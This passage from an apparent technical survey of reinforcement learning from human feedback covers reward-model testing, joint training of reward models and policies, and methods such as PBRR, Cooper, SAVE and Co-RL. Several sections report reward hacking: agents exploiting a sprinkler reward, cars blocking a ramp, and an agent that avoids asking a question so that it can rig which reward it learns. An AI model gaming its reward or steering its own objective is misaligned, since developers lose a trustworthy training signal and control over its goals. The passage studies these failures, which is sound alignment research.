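Chance explains some of the disagreement too. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with policy quality, but its Spearman correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37. Their two comparison benchmarks had even lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. With six reward models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect how precisely they measured each reward model's accuracy and don't account for the uncertainty from testing only six models.

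### A testing procedure

These results support using tests that need little compute to reject bad reward models, then choosing among the rest by training a policy with each. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step has some experimental support.

1. Fix the policy, prompts and optimiser, and decide how to measure success. The measure should not share the reward model's likely biases. Known answers or program checks suit some tasks, and human votes suit others. A language-model judge is cheaper, but the developer should first test it for a preference for length or formatting.

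2. Run a benchmark to remove clearly weak reward models. Look at the weakest categories as well as the average, and don't treat differences of a few points among good models as a ranking. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion.

3. Score the policy's own responses to prompts from the intended use. With 500 prompts and 32 responses to each, the developer generates 16,000 responses once and can reuse them for every reward model. Check whether the quality of the selected response falls as n increases, and whether scores differ enough within each prompt. For a generative reward model, also check a sample of its reasons. This step requires no policy training, but people may have to judge responses that a program can't check.

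4. Include a reward model that matches the policy. If the strongest candidate has another lineage or used different training prompts, apply its training method to a model from the policy's own lineage. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the training data with 8 billion parameters, and 1,280 GPU-hours to train a reward model with 70 billion.

5. Train policies on the remaining candidates with the intended optimiser, using more than one random seed. One of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Three reward models with two seeds each would therefore take about 4,600 GPU-hours. Shorter runs cost less but can miss a late collapse like the one with RRM-32B.

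6. Measure the policies at several points during training, and choose by the independent measure instead of the reward. Track length, confidence and other likely side effects at the same time. If people judge the results, small differences require many votes. For an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one policy 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 votes on that pair, compared with an average of 190 per pair in the PPE experiment.

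7. Repeat the tests on the policy's own responses after a substantial change to the policy, prompts or optimiser. A reward model that worked for the previous policy may give the new one little useful signal, or it may reward errors that the previous policy rarely made.

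## Why training the reward model and the policy together is brittle

A policy trained against a reward model for long enough starts to give responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Labeling some of the new responses and updating the reward model on them corrects some errors, but the new training data comes from a policy that the reward model's earlier mistakes have already shaped.

### Three training schedules

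With a fixed reward model, developers collect comparisons, train the reward model once and leave it unchanged while the policy trains. InstructGPT came close to this schedule.

To retrain the reward model in rounds, developers pause policy training at intervals, have people compare the latest policy's responses, update the reward model, and continue. Casper and colleagues describe these fresh labels as the usual remedy for a reward model that is inaccurate on the kinds of responses the policy is moving toward.

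With continuous updating, people label behaviour while the reward model and the policy are both training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this schedule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. The agent learned from the current reward model's scores while people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far.

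Retraining the reward model in rounds and updating it continuously are both forms of joint training. They differ mainly in how far the policy can move between reward model updates. It also matters whether the reward model learns from all past comparisons or only the latest ones, and whether the KL penalty ties the policy to the original reference policy or to the policy from the previous round.

A changing reward also makes reinforcement learning harder. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they work better when the reward changes. In the robot tasks, they also adjusted the bonus for varied actions, since a policy may otherwise explore too little to adapt. Average performance on these tasks was comparable to performance with the true reward, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs.

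### How an error can feed itself

Casper and colleagues describe a dilemma about whether to train the reward model jointly with the policy. A reward model trained only on old data is likely to be wrong about new kinds of response, and optimisation leads the policy towards those responses. A jointly trained reward model learns from the new responses, but its errors influence which responses it is trained on. Features it overrates gradually become more common in the data, and features it underrates disappear. This is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the distribution of its own future data.

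Suppose a policy writes in two equally good styles, each half the time, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 points too high. Each round of training applies a KL penalty, with weight β = 0.5, for diverging from the previous round's policy. The optimal policy for each round then multiplies the odds of the overrated style by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. If the policy uses that style with probability p, two random responses to a prompt differ in style with probability 2p(1 − p).

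| Round | Share of overrated style | Pairs that contrast the two styles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 3.5% |

The error shows up only in the contrasting pairs, where labellers choose each style half the time but the reward model predicts that the overrated style will win 62% of the time. With n contrasting pairs, the estimated difference in score has a standard error of about 2/√n, so 64 pairs are needed for an error of 0.5 to equal two standard errors. Getting 64 contrasting pairs would take 128 labelled pairs at the start and about 1,800 after four rounds.

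The table keeps the error fixed at 0.5. In practice, a developer who labelled 1,000 pairs at the start would have about 500 contrasting ones, which would probably be enough to correct the error. The loop is more dangerous when an error is not corrected early, for example because labels are scarce or because the overrated style happened to accompany better answers in the early pairs.

Keeping old comparisons helps. If the developer labels 1,000 pairs at the start and another 1,000 after each of four rounds, the last batch has only about 35 contrasting pairs, but all five batches together have about 1,230.

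Correcting the reward model late stops the drift but doesn't reverse it. Once both styles score the same, the optimal policy under this KL penalty is the previous policy, which still uses the overrated style 98% of the time. If the penalty instead measures divergence from the original policy in every round, use of the overrated style never rises above 73% and returns to 50% when the scores are equal. However, this penalty also limits how far useful changes can accumulate.

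In this example the policy loses variety but no true reward, because the styles are equally good. If the favoured style were 0.2 points worse and still scored 0.5 points higher, the shares would be the same and the average true reward would fall by about 0.1 points.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a similar loop in a small grid world. An agent had to water tomatoes by visiting them, but a hand-written reward function also gave it reward for standing at a sprinkler. One of the methods tested learned a correction to this function from comparisons between runs of the current policy.

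The first policy headed straight for the sprinkler and passed some tomatoes on the way. Runs that visited more of those tomatoes won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward along that route. The next policy stayed in the same part of the grid, and the comparisons never covered the tomatoes in the other half. Further rounds repeated the pattern, and performance did not improve. The simulated labeller used the true reward, so the problem was which runs it compared.

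Casper and colleagues class the difficulties of joint training as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them.

### Early experiments with fixed and changing rewards

To test whether their agents needed labels throughout training, Christiano and colleagues compared the full method with a version that collected all its comparisons at the beginning. The labels came from the tasks' true rewards, so human error did not affect the results. They used 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

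The version trained only on early labels did poorly. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the agent's behaviour, which kept changing the situations it encountered, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning and not only before it.

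The result probably overstates the problem for language models. The early comparisons in these experiments showed an untrained agent acting at random, so they provided little information about skilled play. A language model can usually write sensible answers before RLHF starts, so the first comparisons cover much of what developers care about.

Starting joint training too soon was also risky. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on early clips before reinforcement learning began, to make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

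A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward model from their best run and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some of these agents exploited the frozen reward model even though the agent originally trained alongside it had done well, so a good final policy did not prove that the final reward model was good.

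*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a related weakness in language models, which Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 after training an assistant to be helpful and harmless. The higher their reward model scored two responses, the less accurately it predicted which one people would choose. Because the policy is trained to produce high-scoring responses, it was moving toward responses that the reward model judged less accurately.

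New labels don't always repair such errors, as the 50 rounds of retraining in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments showed.

### How often to collect new labels

Developers who retrain in rounds have to decide how long to train the policy between batches of labels. According to Casper and colleagues, the policy doesn't make full use of the existing labels if the interval is too short, and it reaches responses on which the reward model is unreliable if the interval is too long.

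Suppose a developer can afford to label 1,000 pairs of responses, and the reward model overrates a kind of response that the initial policy gives once in a thousand attempts. If all the pairs come from the initial policy, about two of them will compare an overrated response with an ordinary one. If the developer instead labels 500 pairs, trains the policy until it gives the overrated response 10% of the time, and then labels 500 pairs from the new policy, about 90 pairs in the second batch will make that comparison. However, the first reward model will have only half as much data.

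In the example with two styles, by contrast, later labels were less informative. The number of informative pairs is highest when half of the responses have the feature. New labels are therefore most useful after a rare error becomes noticeable but before it dominates the policy's responses.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels more slowly as training went on. The labelling rate was inversely proportional to the time spent training, so each doubling of training time received roughly the same number of labels. They called this label annealing and said it balanced having a good reward model early on with being able to adapt it as the agent reached new situations.

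The reward keeps rising during overoptimisation, so it is hard to tell from the reward alone when new labels are due. Casper and colleagues note that the problem is difficult to detect without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring. They suggest tracking the KL divergence from the initial policy or disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Neither measure reliably detects a common behaviour that all the reward models overrate.

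More labels can also make the policy temporarily worse. In the tomato grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version of Christiano's method that learned the reward from scratch, and its performance rose and fell as new labels arrived. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counted only the first visit. This mistake fit the data because runs that visited more tomatoes always won their comparisons. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know whether to stop before or after such a drop.

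### Testing a learned reward on a new policy

McKinney and colleagues built on the experiment with frozen Atari rewards and examined what makes a learned reward fail on a new policy. Their relearning test has four steps:

1. Train a reward model and a policy jointly.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train a new, randomly initialised policy on the frozen reward.
4. Measure the new policy's true reward and compare it with that of the original, co-trained policy.

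The co-trained policy can perform well even if the final reward model is poor. It may have learned the basic skills from earlier versions of the reward model, so the final version only has to keep its behavior from getting worse. A new policy has to learn everything from the final version, including what to do in situations that the co-trained policy has long since stopped encountering.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for using its motors. Each run had 50 rounds and used 2,000 comparisons in total, with simulated labellers who chose using the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the policy trained during these rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each setting, they trained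 ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

More training improved the co-trained policies but made the new policies worse. A developer who looked only at the co-trained policy would therefore have chosen the settings that produced the least reusable reward models.

McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the comparisons. In a run with 8 million steps, the policy quickly became good, so most clips showed high-reward behaviour. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. The researchers suggest that the reward model in the longer run fitted the high-reward region too closely and gave little guidance on how to reach it from a random start.

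This explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because longer training changed the quality of the clips and possibly their variety. A more direct test would keep the training time fixed and add comparisons of poor and middling behaviour.

In a second task, a different design choice mattered. A wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The co-trained policies spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside. A single reward network sometimes gave very high scores to the outside for no good reason. When such a score exceeded every score inside, it could lead a new policy to go outside.

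With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the co-trained ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. Averaging reduced the random errors outside, so they were less likely to exceed the true rewards inside. The ensemble hardly changed the co-trained policies' performance, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit. As with the ensembles discussed earlier, averaging reduces only errors that the networks don't share.

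In a simpler grid world, where the agent had to reach one corner of a room, longer training did not make new policies noticeably worse. The learned reward function still deteriorated, as its EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment a policy either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

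A failed relearning test matters most to developers who want to reuse the reward model, for instance with a better training algorithm or a different policy network. Developers who need only a policy for the environment it was trained in can keep that policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward model fails the test has learned a policy from preferences and should not count as having learned a reward function.

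The experiments used simple simulated tasks, and the results may not carry over directly to language models. A new policy in RLHF normally starts from a fine-tuned language model rather than random behaviour, so it doesn't have to learn basic skills from the reward model. But the same kind of gap could appear if later rounds of labelling included only polished answers and the reward model lost the ability to rank ordinary ones. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds would reduce this risk.

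Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later applied a similar test to their own method, which corrects a hand-written reward by comparing the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy. They trained new policies with different random seeds in simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, and most came close to the best achievable performance. When the new policies trained for longer than the policies used during reward learning, performance improved in the pandemic task but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during reward learning. In the main experiments on these three tasks, policies started from the reference policy's weights. If the new ones did too, this was an easier test than starting from random behaviour.

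### When an agent can influence what it learns to want

In the loop with two styles, the policy changes its training signal as a side effect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has an incentive to change that signal, because it knows how the learning process works and tries to maximise whichever reward function it ends up with.

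In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child can earn 10 points under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor reward function.

Let h be the complete history of what the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process then assigns to reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if

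P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum is over the possible environments μ. In other words, facts about the environment determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. This is the case if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same answer.

A weaker condition is that the agent can't push the result in a chosen direction on average. The process is unriggable if the average learned reward function,

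Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. Suppose each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is 50%, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

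If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But asking the mother would be the worse choice if either reward function were held fixed.

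Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a grid-world version of the problem. Money was one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step away in the other, and every step lost the agent 0.1 points. In one setting, both parents would have said "doctor". Without asking, the agent gave each reward function a probability of one half, so it valued taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have made the doctor's reward function certain and left at most 1 point to earn. The agent therefore learned to take the money without asking. Its true reward was −0.1, whereas taking the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

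By these definitions, the loop with two styles is riggable. If the policy drops one style, the error remains, because correcting it takes comparisons that the policy generates by keeping both styles common. The average learned reward therefore depends on the policy. But ordinary RLHF lacks the incentive in Armstrong's model, because it trains the policy to score well with the current reward model and does not reward it for making the next one easier to satisfy. An agent would have that incentive if its objective also included rewards from later versions of the reward model.

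Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy that defines the reward as what the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward function was the one she would have named. The agent could no longer gain by avoiding the question, and it learned to take the stethoscope.

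This remedy is hard to combine with retraining in rounds, because developers would have to specify the default policy in advance and work out what labels it would have produced. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, and developers collect fresh labels in order to modify the reward model during training.

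## Methods that update the reward model during training

Updating the reward model during training requires labels for the new data. These labels can come from people, a program that checks answers, or the models' judgments of their own output. An update brings the learned reward closer to the true one only if the labels carry information about the true reward.

### Retraining in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds. The experiment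 compared several options for each of three choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average or lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with their average weights |
| Policy's starting point | Original fine-tuned model; last round's policy; a blend of last round's start and end |

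In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model still had positive gold scores at that divergence, whichever data option was used. Training on data from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four.

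Keeping all the data may help largely because there is more of it. By the fourth round, that option had 4,000 pairs and the others had 1,000. The fixed-size sample also mixed old and new responses, but it did only slightly better than the latest round alone. A reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the initial policy would show how much the later policies' responses add.

Combining the reward models did not clearly beat using only the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter models, or taking the lowest score, performed almost as well as training on all the data.

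The policy's starting point in each round mattered more. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves a better reward model with few alternatives to reinforce. The same problem appeared in the previous section's two-style example, where correcting the reward late did not bring back the abandoned style. Results with blending improved steadily, but the worst seeds did not recover.

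Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most robust option, but each round discards the previous policy's progress. Restarting also resembles a relearning test, because every reward model has to train a policy from the same starting point.

The fresh labels in this experiment come from the gold model, so they are correct by definition. The result therefore shows what retraining can do with correct labels, and is weaker evidence of what it can do when labellers share a bias.

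### Repairing a hand-written reward

Preference-based reward repair (PBRR), the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed, also works in rounds but starts from a reward that a person has written. In a traffic simulation, for example, that reward was average speed, and the policy learned to make autonomous cars block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. PBRR leaves the written reward in place and learns a correction g:

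r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

In each round, the labeller compares runs of the current policy with runs of a fixed reference policy. The loss for g is

preference loss + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B.

The total correction over run τ is g(τ). A is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly, so it discourages corrections where none seem necessary. B is the average of g(τ)² over the preferred runs in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly.

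Suppose the written reward gives 10 to a run that blocks the ramp and 6 to a reference run, but the labeller prefers the reference run. Raising the reference run's reward to 11 or lowering the other run's to 5 would fix the ranking. B favours lowering the other run's reward, which removes the incentive to block the ramp instead of adding an incentive to copy the reference policy. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the method can still correct a written reward that is too low.

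PBRR was tested in four simulated tasks with three seeds each. After two updates, it did better than every competing method, except in the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss lowered performance and made it less stable in all four tasks. Using half the labels to compare the current policy's runs with one another hurt early performance in the tomato and pandemic tasks, though it eventually helped in the pandemic task.

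With a fixed reference policy, the trained policy is also guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference if retraining on the repaired reward leaves it unchanged. This guarantee assumes that the labels are error-free and depend on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, that they cover every pair of runs from the two policies, and that the repaired reward fits them all. The unchanged policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs score at least as high under that reward as the reference runs. Because the reward fits the labels, the labels rank the runs the same way.

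This guarantee means the policy will be no worse than the reference policy, but it may not be the best policy. The theorem also assumes labels without noise, while the simulated labels in the experiments were noisy. A repaired reward can still fail under long training, as it did on the insulin task in the retraining check described earlier.

### Updating at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step, using mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the question, the known answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct. A rule-based checker is also available, but it often rejects correct answers written in an unusual format. On one test, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses.

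Cooper uses the checker where it is reliable. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the reward model scores them.
2. GRPO updates the policy on those scores.
3. The method picks at random one response that the checker accepts.
4. A language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. The checker tests the result, and the model tries again if the answer still passes.
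5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. If no valid pair exists, it skips the question.

With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to under 52% near step 120, while the training reward jumped to almost 1, its maximum. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives the published final results for two small policies.

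| Reward | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | Llama 1B, GSM8K | Llama 1B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.10% | 54.63% | 50.39% | 29.58% |
| Checker only | 76.44% | 57.55% | 56.56% | 34.20% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.78% | 29.70% | 36.32% | 20.70% |
| Cooper | 77.02% | 58.05% | 57.14% | 34.88% |

The collapse appears with both policies, so it is not in doubt, but its size is uncertain. The table gives 29.70% on MATH500 for the fixed model, while the description of the training curve gives 52%, perhaps because the figures come from different points in training. The published average for that model over five benchmarks is 38.91%, but its five scores average 29.17%.

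Cooper's lead over the checker is much smaller. On MATH500 it is half a percentage point, which is equivalent to 2.5 problems out of 500. So although the experiment is good evidence that updating the reward model made a learned reward work, it only weakly supports using a learned reward where a checker exists.

The reward model scored 89.42% on a test of answer checking before reinforcement learning, and its accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's updates. Only the frozen version collapsed, although the two versions had almost the same test scores, so the benchmark would not have revealed the risk of collapse.

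It's less clear why the updates work. Cooper makes the wrong answers in its pairs by rewriting correct solutions, so it doesn't train directly on the responses that fooled the fixed model. The pairs may still teach the reward model to rely on the final answer instead of other cues, but the published comparisons don't isolate this effect.

### Signals from the policy itself

Two methods from 2026 use information from the policy in place of new outside labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes as it processes text. These let the reward model adapt with little extra computation as the policy changes. But hidden states describe the policy and don't directly indicate which answer a person would prefer.

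Wang and colleagues' own method, SAVE, uses the policy's responses. It adds a second output to the reward model, a value head, which estimates the average score V(x) that the current policy will get on prompt x. The policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model computes each one's advantage:

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x).

Responses with a positive advantage a count as good and those with a negative one as bad. To drop responses whose advantage is close to zero, the method keeps only those for which σ(|a|) is at least a threshold that falls to 0.5 during training. For example, a response that scores 2.0 where V(x) is 1.2 has σ(0.8) = 0.69, so it is kept only when the threshold is 0.69 or lower. The method then trains the reward model to score the remaining good responses further above V(x) and the bad ones further below. It skips a prompt if its remaining responses are all good or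 all bad.

SAVE therefore takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates agreement, agreeable responses tend to be placed in the good group, and the update raises their scores again. SAVE can sharpen judgements that are already mostly right, but it has no outside information to correct a confident mistake.

The method's measured gains are modest. Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to generate responses. The table shows average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks.

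| Reward model training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4% |
| Highest- against lowest-scoring response in each group | 76.1% |
| Group's mean score in place of the value head | 68.6% |
| SAVE, policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group forces the reward model to separate them even when both are correct. Using the group's mean score has a related flaw, since some responses always fall below the mean, however good the group is. This may be why using the mean works so badly.

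The effect on policies is easier to see. The next table compares Qwen3 policies using a language-model judge.

| Policy training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.01% | 31.9% |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 51.68% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with R2M | 52.00% | 32.6% |
| GRPO with SAVE | 53.28% | 33.5% |
| New policy on SAVE's final reward model | 54.24% | 33.9% |

The last row is a relearning test, which SAVE's reward model passes because the new policy did slightly better than the co-trained one. The order was the same with a smaller Qwen2.5 policy on AlpacaEval 2. But GPT-4.1-mini judged all the answers, so matching a preference it shares with the reward model would count as improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human judges would provide stronger evidence.

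### Models that judge themselves or each other

Self-rewarding training removes the separate reward model. In an early version from 2024, a language model repeatedly judged its own answers and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Later versions for reasoning use simpler signals. TTRL rewards a response if its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's samples, while Intuitor and RENT reward the model for being confident in the text it writes.

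*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how training with majority voting changes p, the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. It treats all wrong answers as one. The vote amplifies whichever answer is already more common, so training drives p to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below.

In one set of experiments, TTRL improved at first and then collapsed as its majority answers became less accurate. Models trained with Intuitor and RENT wrote longer and longer responses whose rewards differed less and less, so the models had little to learn from.

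Co-RL trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. No model contributes to its own reward. Under the same simplifications, with equal learning rates and no KL penalty, both models converge to the right answer if

p_A + p_B > 1

and to the wrong one if the sum is below 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, self-rewarding training would leave the second model wrong, while cross-supervision makes both right. The rule also works in reverse, though. With 0.6 and 0.3, the first model would have reached the right answer alone, but the second drags it to the wrong one.

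The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, code and science after training on mathematics problems. Co-RL paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and gave one of them reworded questions.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Known answers | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
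| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

By the end of training, the two larger models scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with TTRL. The gaps in the table are much smaller, so its TTRL scores are probably from before TTRL collapsed.

Differences between the models matter, as they do in an ensemble. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems in cross-family pairs, compared with 19% to 25% in pairs of identical models. Across 12 runs, pairs that agreed less at the end of training gained more over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88.

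Updating the judge also helped. When a fixed Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model reached 55.8%. When both models were trained and each supervised the other, the larger model reached 57.4%, even though the smaller one started out 8 points less accurate.

### Alternating between a judge and a policy

Developers can also alternate between training the reward model on the policy's latest answers and training the policy on the reward model's scores, keeping the other model fixed each time. PRIME does this with a reward model that scores the steps of a solution and is trained using checked final answers. On open-ended instructions, which have no checkable answer, Wang and colleagues found that PRIME lowered the Qwen3 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.01% to 43.37%.

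A judge that applies a rubric could follow the same schedule, but the result would depend heavily on its training target. If developers reward the judge for agreeing with people's labels on the policy's newest answers, each update can repair criteria that the policy has learned to satisfy without giving better answers. Rewarding it for agreeing with its own earlier verdicts would not push it to change those criteria. Correct verdicts are not enough, because a generative reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reasons.

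DeepSeek-V4, described in the first section, uses one network as both the policy and the reward model. Every update to the policy therefore also changes the reward model, and only a small set of human annotations keeps its scores from drifting.

### Choosing a reward for the policy it will produce

Ordinary retraining takes the policy's responses as given. But changing the reward also changes which responses the next policy will give. A two-level, or bilevel, formulation includes this effect. Let φ stand for the reward model's parameters. At the lower level, the policy maximises the learned reward r_φ under the KL penalty, which yields the optimal policy from the first section, here written π_φ. At the upper level, the developer chooses φ to maximise what that policy achieves on the true reward R:

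E[R] − β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over the responses of π_φ. Since π_φ is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_φ/β), the gradient of this objective for one prompt is

(1/β) · Cov(R − r_φ, ∇r_φ),

with the covariance over the same responses. The gradient is zero when the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. Errors count according to how often the optimised policy would run into them, and not how often they occur in an old data set.

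Because R is unknown, a practical version minimises the preference loss ℓ on labelled pairs (y, y′) from π_φ. Its gradient has two parts:

E[∇ℓ] + (1/β) · Cov(ℓ, ∇r_φ(y) + ∇r_φ(y′)).

Retraining in rounds uses only E[∇ℓ]. It omits the covariance term, which accounts for how a change in the reward shifts the policy's responses. Cooper and SAVE omit it too, because all three methods hold the sampled responses fixed while they update the reward model.

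Adding the correction can increase the reward model's error. In one example, the reference policy uses two equally good styles equally often, β = 0.5, and the reward model overrates one style by δ points. The loss is lowest at δ = 0. It exceeds this minimum by 0.012 at δ = 0.5 and by 0.025 at δ = 1, but by only 0.015 at δ = 2, because the policy then rarely produces pairs containing both styles, which are needed to reveal the error. Beyond about δ = 1.2, the full gradient increases the error, whereas ordinary retraining would still reduce it. The objective based on the true reward R always pushes δ towards zero, but it requires labels that reveal R.

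Wang and colleagues present SAVE as an approximate two-level game, in which the policy searches for responses on which the reward model's loss is high and the reward model then lowers that loss. They prove that ordinary policy training moves toward such responses if, among other conditions, it increases the reward model's average squared error. This explains how the policy could find hard cases, but the game doesn't supply correct labels for them, because its loss uses the reward model's own labels.

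### Whether both models can settle on the same error

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues (a different team from SAVE's) argue that policies and evaluators trained together often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Under Co-RL's theorem, for example, two models that usually give the same wrong answer reinforce each other's mistake, and the state in which both are always wrong is stable. Their agreement then looks the same as it would if both were right.

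Adding outside labels is the obvious remedy, and the same equations can be used to estimate how many are needed. Suppose a share λ of the updates on a question use the known answer and the rest use the other model's vote over 13 samples. If both models are right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 23% of the time, and the models improve if λ exceeds about 35%. Once both are almost always wrong, λ must exceed 50%. This calculation treats each question separately, so learning from other questions could lower these thresholds. Even so, labels seem to work better when added early than late, which is consistent with the policies that never recovered in the iterated experiments.

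The labels must also be free of the error in question, so new comparisons won't help if the labellers prefer padded answers. A program that checks final answers doesn't favour padding, but it is narrow. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that such a check gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Testing the policy and reward model only as a pair can hide the problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, found something similar in agents that train alongside a bank of written skills, with no learned reward model. After training, rewriting or corrupting the skills cut the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points in the worst case, erasing 52% to 93% of the bank's benefit. This result is only an analogy for joint reward model training, but it supports using relearning tests.

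The table shows which results depend on answers that a program can check or compare.

| Method | Source of new labels in the experiments | Needs checkable or comparable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining in rounds | Gold reward model | No |
| PBRR | Simulated labeller using the true reward | No |
| Cooper | Rule-based checker | Yes |
| PRIME | Checked final answers | Yes |
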